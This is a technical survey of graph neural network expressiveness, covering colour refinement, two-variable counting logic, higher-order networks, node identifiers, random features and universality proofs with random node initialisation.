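Cai and colleagues had already translated colour refinement into logic. The logic in question, written $C^2$, is first-order logic restricted to two variables, $x$ and $y$, but with counting quantifiers. Its basic statements are that two nodes are equal, that they share an edge, written $E(x, y)$, or that a node has a certain colour. We can combine these with "and", "or" and "not", and with quantifiers $\exists^{\geq p}$, which mean "there are at least $p$ nodes such that". Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020),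 in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, give this example:

$$\gamma(x) = \text{Red}(x) \wedge \exists y\,\big(\neg E(x, y) \wedge \exists^{\geq 2} x\,(E(y, x) \wedge \text{Blue}(x))\big).$$

The formula is true of a node $x$ if $x$ is red and some node $y$, not adjacent to $x$, has at least two blue neighbours. In the innermost brackets, $x$ stands for the blue neighbours and no longer for the red node. Reusing the letter keeps the number of variables at two, but we cannot then refer to the red node inside those brackets.

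Colour refinement fails to separate two graphs exactly when they satisfy the same sentences of $C^2$ (formulas about the graph as a whole). It does not separate 2C3 from C6, yet "there is a triangle" is true of 2C3 and false of C6, so this sentence cannot be expressed in $C^2$. Expressing it takes three variables, because two corners must stay fixed while the third is chosen.

Barceló and colleagues asked which properties of nodes a single network can compute correctly on graphs of every size, a stricter demand than separating a given pair of graphs. An ordinary message-passing network with $L$ layers cannot compute $\gamma$, because $y$ may be more than $L$ steps away from $x$ or in a separate part of the graph. The first-order properties that ordinary networks can compute are exactly those expressible in graded modal logic, the part of $C^2$ in which every quantifier ranges over the neighbours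 of the current node.

The remedy is a global readout in every layer, which gives each node an aggregate of all node vectors in the graph. Barceló and colleagues proved that networks of this kind can compute every property expressible in $C^2$. For $\gamma$ the computation goes as follows:

1. Each node counts its blue neighbours and is marked if it has at least two.
2. A global readout counts the marked nodes in the whole graph.
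3. Each node counts its marked neighbours.
4. A red node gets the answer "true" if it has fewer marked neighbours than there are marked nodes in total, because some marked node is then not adjacent to it.

The general construction has one coordinate for each part of the formula, with value 1 at nodes where that part is true and 0 elsewhere. The number of layers depends on the formula but not on the graph.

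A global readout does not separate C6 from 2C3, because the aggregate over six equal vectors is the same in both graphs. The same induction shows that adding a readout never lets a network separate two graphs that colour refinement cannot. The readout does help the network compute properties of single nodes that depend on distant parts of the graph.

Barceló and colleagues also trained such networks. The simplest task was to find the red nodes in graphs that contain a blue node somewhere. One layer with a global readout did this perfectly, even on graphs larger than those in training. Without a readout, seven layers reached only 89% accuracy on training graphs that were simple lines, where answering "false" for every node would have scored about 80%. On a formula with three nested quantifiers, where about half of the nodes were positive, the best network with readouts classified only 82%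 of the training nodes correctly. Training did not find suitable weights for that formula, although they exist.

They left open whether these networks can compute any first-order property that $C^2$ cannot express. Hauke and Wałęga (2025) showed in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* that the networks can. Their example for directed graphs is whether the edges put all nodes in a single order, with an edge from each node to every later one. A three-layer network can check this by testing that every two nodes share an edge and that no two have the same number of incoming edges. Each formula of $C^2$ counts only up to a fixed number, so it fails on large enough graphs. This doesn't contradict the bound, because for any two graphs that the network separates, some sentence of $C^2$ separates them too, though no single sentence works for all sizes. *The Correspondence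 Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) shows that $C^2$ exactly matches networks that count only up to a fixed limit and also aggregate over non-neighbours.

### Opposite labels

Suppose a dataset consists of pairs of graphs that colour refinement cannot separate, and the two graphs in each pair have opposite labels. Because of the bound, a message-passing network gives both graphs the same output, so it classifies exactly one of them correctly. Apart from rounding errors, its accuracy is exactly 50% before and after training, on both the training pairs and new ones. Random guessing would also average 50%, but its score would vary between tests.

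Training on such data cannot bring the average loss per graph below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If the network assigns probability $p$ to the label 1 for both graphs in a pair, the usual loss for the pair is $-\ln p - \ln(1 - p)$, which is smallest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $2 \ln 2$.

If a fraction $q$ of the graphs belong to such pairs, accuracy can reach at most $1 - q/2$, or 75% when $q$ is one half. Any network that reliably does better must use information that colour refinement lacks. *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) notes that colour refinement separates most graphs in the common benchmarks, so experimenters have to build such datasets on purpose.

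### Properties out of reach

A single pair of graphs can show that a property is out of reach. If colour refinement cannot separate the two graphs and they differ in the property, no message-passing network can compute it. C6 and 2C3 settle the matter for a whole series of properties, most of them from a list by Jegelka:

| Property | C6 | 2C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of triangles | 0 | 2 |
| Length of the shortest cycle | 6 | 3 |
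| Length of the longest cycle | 6 | 3 |
| Number of cycles | 1 | 2 |
| Number of connected parts | 1 | 2 |
| Largest distance between two nodes | 3 | infinite |
| Largest set of mutually adjacent nodes | 2 | 3 |
| Three-node paths with non-adjacent ends | 6 | 0 |

The last row of the table counts only paths whose ends are not adjacent. If we also count paths whose ends are adjacent, both graphs have six, and a network can compute this number from the degrees, because a node of degree $d$ is the middle of $d(d-1)/2$ paths. Jegelka lists subgraphs that networks cannot count but exempts star-shaped patterns, the smallest of which is this path. The table shows that the exemption holds only when paths with adjacent ends are included.

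A network also cannot detect four mutually adjacent nodes, since these occur in the 4×4 rook's graph but not in the Shrikhande graph, and it cannot tell the two graphs apart. The same limit applies to predictions about single nodes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a graph made of a triangle and a separate cycle of length four. All seven nodes get the same vector, so no network can pick out the three in the triangle.

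We can see what goes wrong by drawing everything that reaches a node as a tree, with the node at the top, its neighbours below it, their neighbours below them, and so on. Every node in C6 and 2C3 has the same tree, in which each entry has two entries below it. Three steps around a triangle lead back to the starting node, but in the tree it appears as another entry three levels down, and nothing marks it as the node at the top.

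## Networks on node tuples and networks with node identifiers (2019–2020)

Researchers first tried two ways to get past the bound. Some built networks that work on pairs or triples of nodes, as the higher Weisfeiler-Leman tests do, and keep a vector for each one. These networks are still invariant but need much more memory. Others kept one vector per node and gave each node an identifier, which can take very little memory but may break invariance.

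### Vectors for pairs and triples

Morris and colleagues proposed a higher-order network, the k-GNN, in the same paper as their proof of the bound. It keeps one vector for every set of $k$ nodes. The starting vector records the features of these nodes and the edges among them. Two sets are neighbours if they differ in exactly one node, and each layer combines a set's own vector with the sum of its neighbours' vectors. A 3-GNN separates C6 from 2C3 before its first layer, because 2 of the 20 three-node sets in 2C3 are triangles and C6 has no triangles.

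The k-GNN has the same power as a version of oblivious k-WL that colours sets instead of ordered tuples. Sets carry less information, so a 3-GNN can separate only graphs that 2-WL, in the folklore numbering, also separates. To save memory, Morris and colleagues instead ran a "local" version, which keeps a neighbouring set only if the two exchanged nodes share an edge. *Weisfeiler and Leman go sparse* (2019) describes this local, set-based test as provably weaker than the tuple-based test it proposes.

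Dropping neighbours can nevertheless help. In both C6 and 2C3, a two-node set that is an edge has two edges and six non-edges among its neighbouring sets, and a non-edge has four of each. The full 2-GNN therefore cannot separate the graphs. The local version keeps only two neighbouring sets for each edge. In 2C3 both are edges (the other two sides of the triangle), and in C6 both are non-edges, so the local 2-GNN separates the graphs. The full 2-GNN loses this difference because it sums the neighbours that the local version keeps together with those it drops. Morris and colleagues mention that summing each kind separately, with its own weights, would remedy this.

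They tested the networks on QM9, a set of 133,385 small molecules with twelve physical quantities to predict. A hierarchical version, which feeds the vectors of smaller sets into those of larger ones, had an average error 54% lower than that of an ordinary message-passing network. Errors on four energy-related quantities fell by more than 94%, but the error on one other quantity did not fall.

An invariant graph network of order $k$ stores a vector for each of the $n^k$ ordered tuples of nodes, and each layer applies an equivariant linear map followed by a fixed non-linear function. Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Powerful Graph Networks*, proved that a network of order $k$ can separate every pair of graphs that oblivious $k$-WL separates. Order 3 is therefore at least as powerful as folklore 2-WL, and order 2 is at least as powerful as colour refinement. These networks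 can approximate every invariant function on graphs of a fixed size, but the order must grow with graph size, which makes the result impractical.

The same paper introduced a cheaper design, the provably powerful graph network or PPGN. It stores a vector $X_{uv}$ for each ordered pair of nodes. Each block applies two small neural networks, $m_1$ and $m_2$, to every such vector and computes, coordinate by coordinate,

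$$W_{uv} = \sum_{w \in V} m_1(X_{uw})\, m_2(X_{wv}).$$

In each coordinate this is an ordinary product of two $n \times n$ matrices. The block then joins $W_{uv}$ to the pair's previous vector. Every term of the sum combines the two steps of a path through the same node $w$, which is the information that folklore 2-WL keeps and oblivious 2-WL loses. If $X$ is the adjacency matrix $A$, one product gives $A^2$, whose entries count common neighbours. A second gives $A^3$, whose diagonal counts the three-step walks that return to their start. These counts sum to 0 for C6 and to 12 for 2C3.

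Maron and colleagues proved that PPGN can separate every pair of graphs that 2-WL separates (they call this test 3-WL). It cannot separate any others, because the induction for message passing also works for pairs of nodes. Each new vector depends only on the old one and on a multiset that 2-WL also collects. PPGN therefore still gives the same output for the 4×4 rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, which 2-WL cannot separate.

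| Network | Separating power | Vectors stored | For 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | at most 1-WL | $n$ | 1 thousand |
| PPGN | 2-WL | $n^2$ | 1 million |
| 3-GNN | at most 2-WL | $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ | 166 million |
| Invariant graph network, order 3 | at least 2-WL | $n^3$ | 1 billion |

If each vector has 64 coordinates of four bytes, storing one layer's vectors for a graph with 1,000 nodes takes about 0.26 megabytes with message passing, 256 megabytes with PPGN and 256 gigabytes with an invariant graph network of order 3. PPGN also needs on the order of $n^3$ steps for each matrix product. It needs just as much memory and time when the graph has few edges, because it stores a vector for every pair of nodes, whether or not an edge joins them.

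PPGN had a lower error on QM9 than three earlier networks, including the k-GNN, for nine of the twelve quantities. The extra power made less difference on graph classification. The best of three PPGN variants was slightly more accurate than GIN on the chemical dataset NCI1 (83.2% against 82.7%) but less accurate on the social network dataset IMDB-BINARY (73.0% against 75.1%).

### A value that comes back after three steps

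Identifiers solve the problem of C6 and 2C3 with ordinary message passing. Suppose one node starts with the number 1 and all others with 0, and in each layer every node replaces its number by the sum of its neighbours' numbers. The marked node then holds:

| Graph | Start | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2C3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The 2 after two layers comes from walks to either neighbour and back, which exist in both graphs. The 2 after three layers comes from walks around a triangle in either direction, while no three-step walk in C6 returns to its start.

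To let every node run this check at once, we can give each of the $n$ nodes a one-hot identifier, a vector with a 1 in that node's own coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Any other distinct values also work if the network keeps enough information to compare them. The tree of messages that reach a node has eight entries three levels down. The node's own value appears in two of these entries in 2C3 and in none in C6. The check depends only on whether values are equal, so it works for every assignment of distinct identifiers.

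### Averaging over all orderings

Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Pooling for Graph Representations*, removed the dependence on the assignment by averaging over all of them. Let $f(G, \pi)$ be the output of a network when the ordering $\pi$ determines which node gets which one-hot identifier. Relational pooling computes

$$\bar{f}(G) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} f(G, \pi).$$

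Renumbering the nodes only reorders the terms of the average, so the average is invariant even though $f$ is not. If the features come from a finite set and $f$ is expressive enough, any two non-isomorphic graphs have different averages. With GIN as $f$, the average is strictly more powerful than colour refinement.

The sum is infeasible to compute for all but tiny graphs, since a graph with 41 nodes has about $3 \times 10^{49}$ orderings. Node features can reduce the number a little. In a molecule with one carbon, two hydrogen and two oxygen atoms, only atoms of the same element need identifiers to tell them apart, which leaves four assignments instead of 120. In general, Murphy and colleagues draw a random ordering for each graph at each training step and average over a few random orderings at test time.

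This makes training minimise the average loss over orderings instead of the intended loss, which is the loss of the average output. For the usual convex losses, the average loss is an upper bound on the intended one. Minimising it also favours weights that give the right answer under each ordering, which training on the exact average would not require.

The experiment used circular skip-link graphs, in which the nodes form a cycle and each node also has edges to the nodes $R$ steps away in either direction. Murphy and colleagues took 41 nodes and ten values of $R$ that give non-isomorphic graphs. Every node has degree 4, so colour refinement cannot separate the graphs. The task was to predict $R$. The dataset contained 15 copies of each graph with the nodes numbered differently, 150 in all, and the networks were tested by five-fold cross-validation.

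| Validation accuracy over five rounds | Mean | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| GIN with relational pooling | 37.6% | 43.3% | 10.0% | 53.3% |

GIN stays at chance level, as the bound implies. Relational pooling scores above chance, which shows that it can separate graphs GIN cannot, but in one round it did no better than chance. The low scores are striking because the validation set contains only renumbered copies of the ten training graphs. *Improving Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) reuses these graphs for an invariant network and trains on one copy of each, because further copies would add nothing. The networks of Murphy and colleagues were expressive enough for the task but had not learned to give the same answer under different identifiers.

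Adding identifiers to a strong existing network and averaging over 20 orderings at test time raised its ROC-AUC from 0.812 to 0.832 for predicting whether a molecule inhibits HIV. ROC-AUC is the probability that the network scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so chance level is 0.5. ROC-AUC hardly changed on two other molecular datasets.

### What identifiers make possible in principle

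Loukas approached identifiers through distributed computing, where each node of a graph is a computer that exchanges messages with its neighbours. Loukas (2019), in *What graph neural networks cannot learn*, showed that a message-passing network can compute anything that a Turing machine can compute from a connected graph, if four conditions hold:

- every node has a unique identifier;
- the functions in each layer are themselves powerful enough to compute anything computable;
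- there are at least as many layers as the largest distance between two nodes;
- the vectors can be as long as necessary.

In such a network, each node passes on everything it has received so far. Identifiers let it match messages that describe the same node and combine them into a single description of the graph. Once messages have crossed the whole graph, every node has a full copy of it and can run any algorithm on that copy. Most of the computation happens inside the layer functions, and the theorem sets no limit on how large or slow these may be.

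Loukas also proved that identifiers are not enough if the network is small. A vector with $w$ coordinates can carry only a limited number of bits across an edge in one layer, and some problems require a lot of information to cross a few edges. To detect cycles of a given odd length of at least 5, a network with $d$ layers needs $d \times w$ to be at least of order $n / \log n$ on some graphs. For even lengths of at least 4, the bound is $\sqrt{n} / \log n$. These are worst-case bounds for networks without a readout and with nodes that have no access to random numbers. A sufficiently powerful readout could reconstruct the graph after one layer, because it receives every node's list of neighbours.

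Loukas trained 240 networks to decide whether a graph contains a cycle of length four. The graphs had between 8 and 44 nodes, and the networks had 5 to 20 layers and vectors with 2 to 20 coordinates. On graphs with 16 nodes or fewer, even small networks classified every test graph correctly. On larger graphs, no network exceeded 95% accuracy, and on the largest, the best network stayed below 80%, although the cycles still had only four nodes. Accuracy depended strongly on depth times width, $d \times w$, in line with the theory. However, the experiment cannot rule out that a better training method would have succeeded.

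### Colouring only the nodes that look alike

Dasoulas, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Coloring graph neural networks for node disambiguation*, assigned identifiers only to distinguish nodes with identical features. Their method, CLIP, groups these nodes by their features and gives the members of each group different colours. The five-atom molecule above again has four possible colourings, and C6, whose nodes have no features, has 720. CLIP runs a message-passing network on several random colourings, sums the node vectors for each, takes the coordinate-wise maximum over the colourings, and passes the result to a small neural network.

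CLIP with all colourings is invariant and universal on graphs up to a fixed size, even with one layer of message passing. This is because features and colours together identify each node, so a list of all nodes with their neighbours describes the graph completely. Two non-isomorphic graphs therefore never produce the same list, whichever colourings are used. Unlike the theorem on relational pooling, this result also covers arbitrary real-valued features.

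Sampling colourings at random makes the output random. Dasoulas and colleagues proved that the version with one random colouring is still universal on average, meaning that its expected output can approximate any continuous invariant function. A single run may be far from that average. Sampling more colourings reduces the spread, but the computation grows in proportion to their number. They also warn that a network with only one layer may generalise poorly, since the readout then has to do nearly all the computation.

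### Random features

One-hot identifiers and colours need more coordinates as graphs get larger, so the largest size must be known in advance. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2020), in *Random Features Strengthen Graph Neural Networks*, avoided this by drawing a random value for each node independently from one fixed distribution. They appended the value to the node's existing features, so this is partial random node initialisation (partial RNI). Two nodes may receive the same value, but one network can process graphs of any size.

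Their main theorem applies to any distance $L$, maximum degree $\Delta$, finite set of possible features and collection of local structures, such as those in which the node lies on a triangle. For any such choice, there is a distribution for the random values and a setting of GIN's weights that work for graphs of every size with degrees up to $\Delta$. For each node, with high probability over the draw, the output is above 0.5 if the part of the graph within $L$ steps of the node belongs to the collection and below 0.5 otherwise.

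1. Suppose all nodes within $L + 1$ steps of a node $v$ have different random values. In the tree of everything that reaches $v$, entries with the same value are then the same node. Merging them recovers the actual neighbourhood.
2. GIN can encode this tree without loss. Because degrees, features and random values are all limited, there are finitely many such trees, and a final MLP can assign the correct answer to each.
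3. The neighbourhood has fewer than $\Delta^{L+2}$ nodes, so it has fewer than $\Delta^{2(L+2)}$ pairs. If no value has a probability above $p$, each pair coincides with probability at most $p$. Choosing $p = \varepsilon / \Delta^{2(L+2)}$ keeps the risk of any coincidence below $\varepsilon$.

The size of the graph does not appear in the last step, so the same weights work for all sizes. But the guarantee applies to one node at a time. In a large enough graph, some nodes will have coinciding values nearby, and the network could then give a wrong answer to a question about the whole graph, such as whether it contains a triangle. The theorem also does not cover distinctions that depend on structures wider than $L$ steps, such as telling a cycle of sixty nodes from two cycles of thirty.

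Random values also let a network distinguish nodes whose surroundings are identical at every distance. A dominating set is a set of nodes such that every other node has a neighbour in it. Two opposite nodes dominate C6, but an ordinary message-passing network treats all six nodes alike, so it can dominate the graph only by selecting all six, three times as many as necessary. In general, such a network cannot guarantee a set smaller than $\Delta + 1$ times the minimum. Sato and colleagues proved that a network with random features can achieve a factor of $H(\Delta + 1) + \varepsilon$, where $H(k) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}$ and $\varepsilon > 0$ can be arbitrarily small. For $\Delta = 3$, the factor falls from 4 to about 2.08.

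In the proof, the network imitates a greedy algorithm that repeatedly selects the node covering the most uncovered nodes and breaks ties with the random values. A node's selection can depend on earlier selections nearby, but long chains of dependence are rare, so a fixed number of layers is enough for nearly all nodes. A similar argument applies to maximum matching, the largest set of edges that share no nodes. With random features, the network comes within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the optimum. Without them, it cannot guarantee any finite factor, because in C6 it would again have to select either all six edges, which do not form a matching, or none.

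Sato and colleagues then tested whether training finds such solutions. They used only random graphs in which every node has degree 3, so ordinary networks could not tell any two nodes apart. In the triangle task, a node is positive if two of its neighbours are adjacent. In the clustering task, the network predicts what share of the pairs of a node's neighbours are adjacent. In the third task, it predicts which nodes the greedy algorithm puts in the dominating set. Each task had 1,000 training graphs with 20 nodes each and two test sets of 1,000 graphs, one with 20 nodes per graph and one with 100. They drew the random values from 0, 0.01, …, 0.99. They tested GIN and a graph convolutional network (GCN), a simpler design with mean aggregation. The scores are ROC-AUC, averaged over the classes in the clustering task.

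| Task | Nodes per test graph | GIN or GCN | GIN with random features | GCN with random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 20 | 0.500 | 0.908 | 0.855 |
| Triangle | 100 | 0.500 | 0.926 | 0.877 |
| Clustering | 20 | 0.500 | 0.811 | 0.784 |
| Clustering | 100 | 0.500 | 0.852 | 0.785 |
| Dominating set | 20 | 0.500 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Dominating set | 100 | 0.500 | 0.810 | 0.769 |

The networks clearly learned to use the random values, including on new graphs and with new draws, but not perfectly. A score of 0.908 means that a node without a triangle scored higher than a node with one about one time in eleven. Part of the error may come from nodes that happen to receive the same random value. Up to ten nodes lie within two steps of a node in these graphs, and with a hundred possible values, at least two of the ten share a value in about 37% of draws. However, only some of these coincidences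 look like a triangle, and Sato and colleagues describe the learned weights as suboptimal.

Scores on graphs with 100 nodes are as good as those on graphs with 20, or better. This is evidence of generalisation across sizes, but the test is a favourable one, because the triangle and clustering tasks depend only on a node's immediate neighbours and every node still has degree 3. The larger graphs may even be easier, since random graphs of this kind contain about the same small number of short cycles whatever their size, so a smaller share of nodes lies near a cycle that could be mistaken for a triangle.

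The dominating set task took 50,000 passes through the data with ten-layer networks, compared with 350 passes with five-layer networks for the other two tasks. On three real datasets of molecules and proteins, random features changed the scores by at most 0.014, usually upwards. Sato and colleagues attribute the small effect to the varied node degrees in real graphs, which already let GIN distinguish most nodes.

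### When the output depends on the labels

Murphy and colleagues give a small example in which node identifiers make a network's output depend on the order in which the nodes are stored. The graph has four nodes, and the network adds each node's input to those of its neighbours and then sums over all nodes. With the nodes' original features, the output is 41 in any storage order. With one-hot identifiers appended in storage order, the output is (41, 2, 3, 3, 4), and exchanging the last two nodes in storage changes it to (41, 2, 3, 4, 3). Any later layer that gives these coordinates different weights can then make different predictions for the same graph.

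A network with identifiers has to learn the invariance that an anonymous network has by design. There are 60 essentially different ways to place six identifiers on C6 and 10 ways to place them on 2C3. The network separates the two graphs reliably only if it gives one answer for all 60 versions of C6 and the other for all 10 versions of 2C3. Each skip-link graph with 41 nodes corresponds to more than $10^{47}$ inputs, and training can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

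In Loukas's experiment, a network given constant inputs or node degrees could not detect four-cycles even in the training graphs. With one-hot identifiers that stayed with the same nodes in every graph, it solved the task exactly. When the identifiers changed from graph to graph, it failed to generalise to the test graphs. Fixed identifiers therefore suit data in which every graph has the same nodes, such as repeated measurements from one set of sensors, but not molecules, because the atoms in one molecule don't correspond to those in another.

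Random features change the assignment on every run, so the network cannot rely on any particular one. To test whether this worked, Sato and colleagues ran a trained network on one test graph with 20 different random draws and plotted its vectors for four nodes, two that belong to a triangle and two that do not. The vectors moved with every draw, but those for the two kinds of node stayed mostly separate.

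## The proof that random initialisation removes the limit at a fixed graph size (2020–2021)

Sato and colleagues had shown that random features help with questions about a node's surroundings up to a fixed distance, such as whether the node lies on a triangle. How much they help with arbitrary functions of a whole graph remained open. In *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization* (2020), Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues proved that message-passing networks with random node initialisation can approximate every invariant function on graphs up to any fixed size.

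### Approximation with high probability

Let $\mathcal{G}_n$ be the set of graphs with at most $n$ nodes and no features, and let $f$ be an invariant function that assigns a real number to each of them. With random initialisation, a network's output on a graph $G$ is a random variable $X(G)$. The network $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-approximates $f$ if, for every graph $G$ in $\mathcal{G}_n$,

$$\Pr\big(|f(G) - X(G)| \leq \varepsilon\big) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

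$\varepsilon$ is the largest output error we accept, and $\delta$ is the largest share of draws in which the error may exceed $\varepsilon$. Suppose $f$ is the length of the longest cycle, which is 6 for C6 and 3 for 2C3. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.05$, rounding the output to the nearest whole number gives the exact length in at least 95% of draws for every graph in $\mathcal{G}_n$, including these two.

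Abboud and colleagues proved (Theorem 1) that for every $n$, every invariant $f$ and all positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, some message-passing network with random initialisation and global readouts $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-approximates $f$. The network may depend on $n$, $f$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The only condition on $f$ is invariance, so it can be the length of the longest cycle, which no known algorithm finds quickly on large graphs.

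The proof uses the random numbers to name every node. There are only finitely many graphs with at most $n$ named nodes, so a large enough network can contain a description of each one.

### From random numbers to codes

Each node $v$ starts with the vector $(r_v, 0, \dots, 0)$, where $r_v$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn uniformly and independently of the others. The first layer sends no messages. Each node only converts its own number into a code with $cn^2$ coordinates, where $c$ is $2/\delta$ rounded up to a whole number. Coordinate $j$ of the code is

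$$\sigma\Big(k\, r_v - (j-1)\,\frac{k}{cn^2}\Big), \qquad k = c^2 n^3.$$

Here $k$ is a large number, unrelated to the $k$ in $k$-WL. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1, and leaves other numbers unchanged.

For graphs with up to $n = 10$ nodes and $\delta = 0.1$, $c = 20$, which gives 2,000 coordinates and $k = 400{,}000$. Coordinate $j$ is $\sigma(400{,}000\, r_v - 200(j-1))$. In effect, the layer divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2,000 equal bins and encodes a node in bin $b$ as $b$ ones followed by zeros. A node with $r_v = 0.3141$ falls into bin 629 and gets 629 ones and 1,371 zeros. A node with $r_v = 0.3146$ falls into the next bin and gets 630 ones.

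Two things can go wrong:

- A random number can lie so close to the lower edge of its bin that one coordinate ends up between 0 and 1. With $r_v = 0.314001$, for example, coordinate 629 is 0.4. For a given node and coordinate this has probability $1/k$, and there are $n \times cn^2 = 20{,}000$ such combinations, so the total risk is at most $20{,}000/400{,}000 = 0.05$.
- Two nodes can fall into the same bin, as 0.3141 and 0.3144 do, and get the same code. For two given nodes this has probability $1/2{,}000$. Counting $n^2 = 100$ pairs gives a total risk of at most $100/2{,}000 = 0.05$.

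The risks add up to at most 0.1, the $\delta$ we started with. The bound is slightly loose, since ten nodes form only 45 pairs. The actual probability of failure is about 0.07.

The number of coordinates grows with the square of $n$ because the number of pairs does. It also grows in proportion to $1/\delta$, so reducing the risk from 10% to 1% takes 20,000 coordinates instead of 2,000.

### From codes to a sentence

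If the draw succeeds, every node has its own code of zeros and ones. We can treat each coordinate as a colour that a node either has or lacks, and describe the coloured graph $G$ by a sentence with three parts:

1. For each node $v$ of $G$, exactly one node has the code of $v$.
2. For each pair of nodes $v$ and $w$ of $G$, the nodes with these two codes share an edge if $v$ and $w$ do, and otherwise do not.
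3. No node has any other code.

Any coloured graph that satisfies this sentence is isomorphic to $G$. Abboud and colleagues omit the third part, so a copy of $G$ with an extra node could also satisfy their version. The third part needs only one variable, and adding it leaves the rest of the proof unchanged.

Every part concerns at most two nodes at a time, so the sentence belongs to $C^2$, the two-variable counting logic that message-passing networks with global readouts can compute. The nodes' codes make this possible. Without them, "there is a triangle" needs three variables. If the corners have codes $a$, $b$ and $c$, we can instead say that the nodes with codes $a$ and $b$ share an edge, as do those with codes $b$ and $c$, and those with codes $a$ and $c$. Each of these statements needs only two variables, and all three can reuse the same two.

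If a function $f$ takes only the values 0 and 1, we can join the sentences for all the coloured graphs on which $f$ is 1 with "or". There are finitely many of these sentences, because there are finitely many codes and finitely many graphs with at most $n$ nodes. The combined sentence is still in $C^2$, so by the theorem of Barceló and colleagues some network computes it.

This list also makes the answer independent of which node gets which code. If $f$ is 1 on C6 and 0 on every other graph, the list contains a sentence for each of the 60 ways, up to symmetry, to place six given codes on C6. The list guarantees this invariance in the proof, but a trained network has to learn it from examples.

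### From yes-or-no functions to real values

Because $\mathcal{G}_n$ contains finitely many graphs up to isomorphism, a real-valued $f$ takes finitely many values $y_1, \dots, y_N$. For each value $y_i$, let $g_i(G)$ be 1 if $f(G) = y_i$ and 0 otherwise. The previous steps give a network for each $g_i$. Running these networks side by side and combining their outputs with the linear formula

$$g_1(G)\, y_1 + g_2(G)\, y_2 + \dots + g_N(G)\, y_N$$

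gives $f(G)$, because exactly one $g_i(G)$ is 1. The small errors of the $N$ networks add up, so each must be accurate to within $\varepsilon$ divided by $N$ times the largest $|y_i|$. The networks can all use the same codes, in which case a successful draw is successful for all of them at once.

$N$ can be large. About 12 million non-isomorphic graphs have at most ten nodes, so a function that takes a different value on each needs that many networks side by side.

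### Invariance of the distribution, the mean and a single draw

The random values are independent and identically distributed, so the output has the same distribution, and hence the same mean, for all isomorphic copies of a graph. The output from a single draw can still differ between copies, because it can depend on which node receives which value.

Having the same output distribution on isomorphic graphs is a weak property by itself. A network that ignores all edges and outputs 1 if the average of the random values exceeds one half, and 0 otherwise, has this property, but its output is a coin toss. For the networks in Theorem 1, the output on each draw is within $\varepsilon$ of $f(G)$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, so the outputs on two draws, for the same graph or for isomorphic copies, differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. The theorem guarantees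 this only for the weights in the proof, and a trained network may behave differently.

Running the network several times reduces the remaining randomness, so for yes-or-no questions Grohe requires only that $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ be below one half. If a single draw is wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time with three draws and 0.9% of the time with five.

A network's mean output over all random initialisations is strictly invariant. Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, therefore treat this mean as the function that the network represents. Averaging over more draws only gives a more precise estimate of the mean. If all outputs lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of an average over 100 draws is at most 0.05. If the network also $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-approximates a yes-or-no function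 $f$, its mean is within $\varepsilon + \delta$ of the correct answer.

### Why one random coordinate is enough

The proof randomises only the first coordinate of each node's vector. One real number is enough because the first layer can expand it into as many zeros and ones as are needed for the code. The other coordinates start at 0 but could instead hold deterministic features, such as the element of an atom. Abboud and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore also holds for partial random node initialisation. In theory, adding more random coordinates does no harm, since a network can give them zero weight.

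In the appendix, they also argue that for most graphs it would be enough to randomise a small fraction of the nodes, because message passing spreads the randomness to the others. This is a plausibility argument without a proof. In C6, one random value is not enough, because the two neighbours of the randomised node are still mirror images of each other and get equal vectors. Different random values on two adjacent nodes make every node of C6 unique, because no two nodes have the same pair of distances to those two. In 2C3, however, two random values in one triangle leave the three nodes of the other triangle indistinguishable.

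### Size, training and larger graphs

The network in the proof is far too large to build. For $n = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, there are about $10^{40}$ ways to choose ten of the 2,000 codes and draw a graph on them. The long sentence separately describes each of these graphs on which $f$ is 1, and the network of Barceló and colleagues has a coordinate for every part of the sentence. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may grow exponentially with $n$ and think this is unavoidable for arbitrary functions.

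A counting argument shows that most yes-or-no functions on graphs of a fixed size need a network with a very long description. There are about 12 million non-isomorphic graphs on ten nodes, and so $2^{12\text{ million}}$ such functions. Networks that can be described in $B$ bits, including their weights, can represent at most $2^B$ of them, so most need a description of about 12 million bits. For graphs with 20 nodes, the figure is about $6 \times 10^{38}$ bits. The same argument applies to every kind of model, not only to networks with random initialisation.

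Functions of practical interest may need much less. To express "there is a triangle" in a graph with distinct codes, we need one clause for every set of three codes, or about 1.3 billion clauses for $n = 10$. That is still a lot, but for a fixed $\delta$ the number grows only in proportion to $n^6$. Abboud and colleagues stress that the size of their network depends on how long a description the function needs. Their construction needs longer node vectors, whose length one can choose freely, whereas a higher-order network must store a vector for every tuple of nodes. In 2021 Grohe listed a related question as open, namely whether networks of polynomial size with random initialisation can compute every yes-or-no property that threshold circuits of polynomial size can compute.

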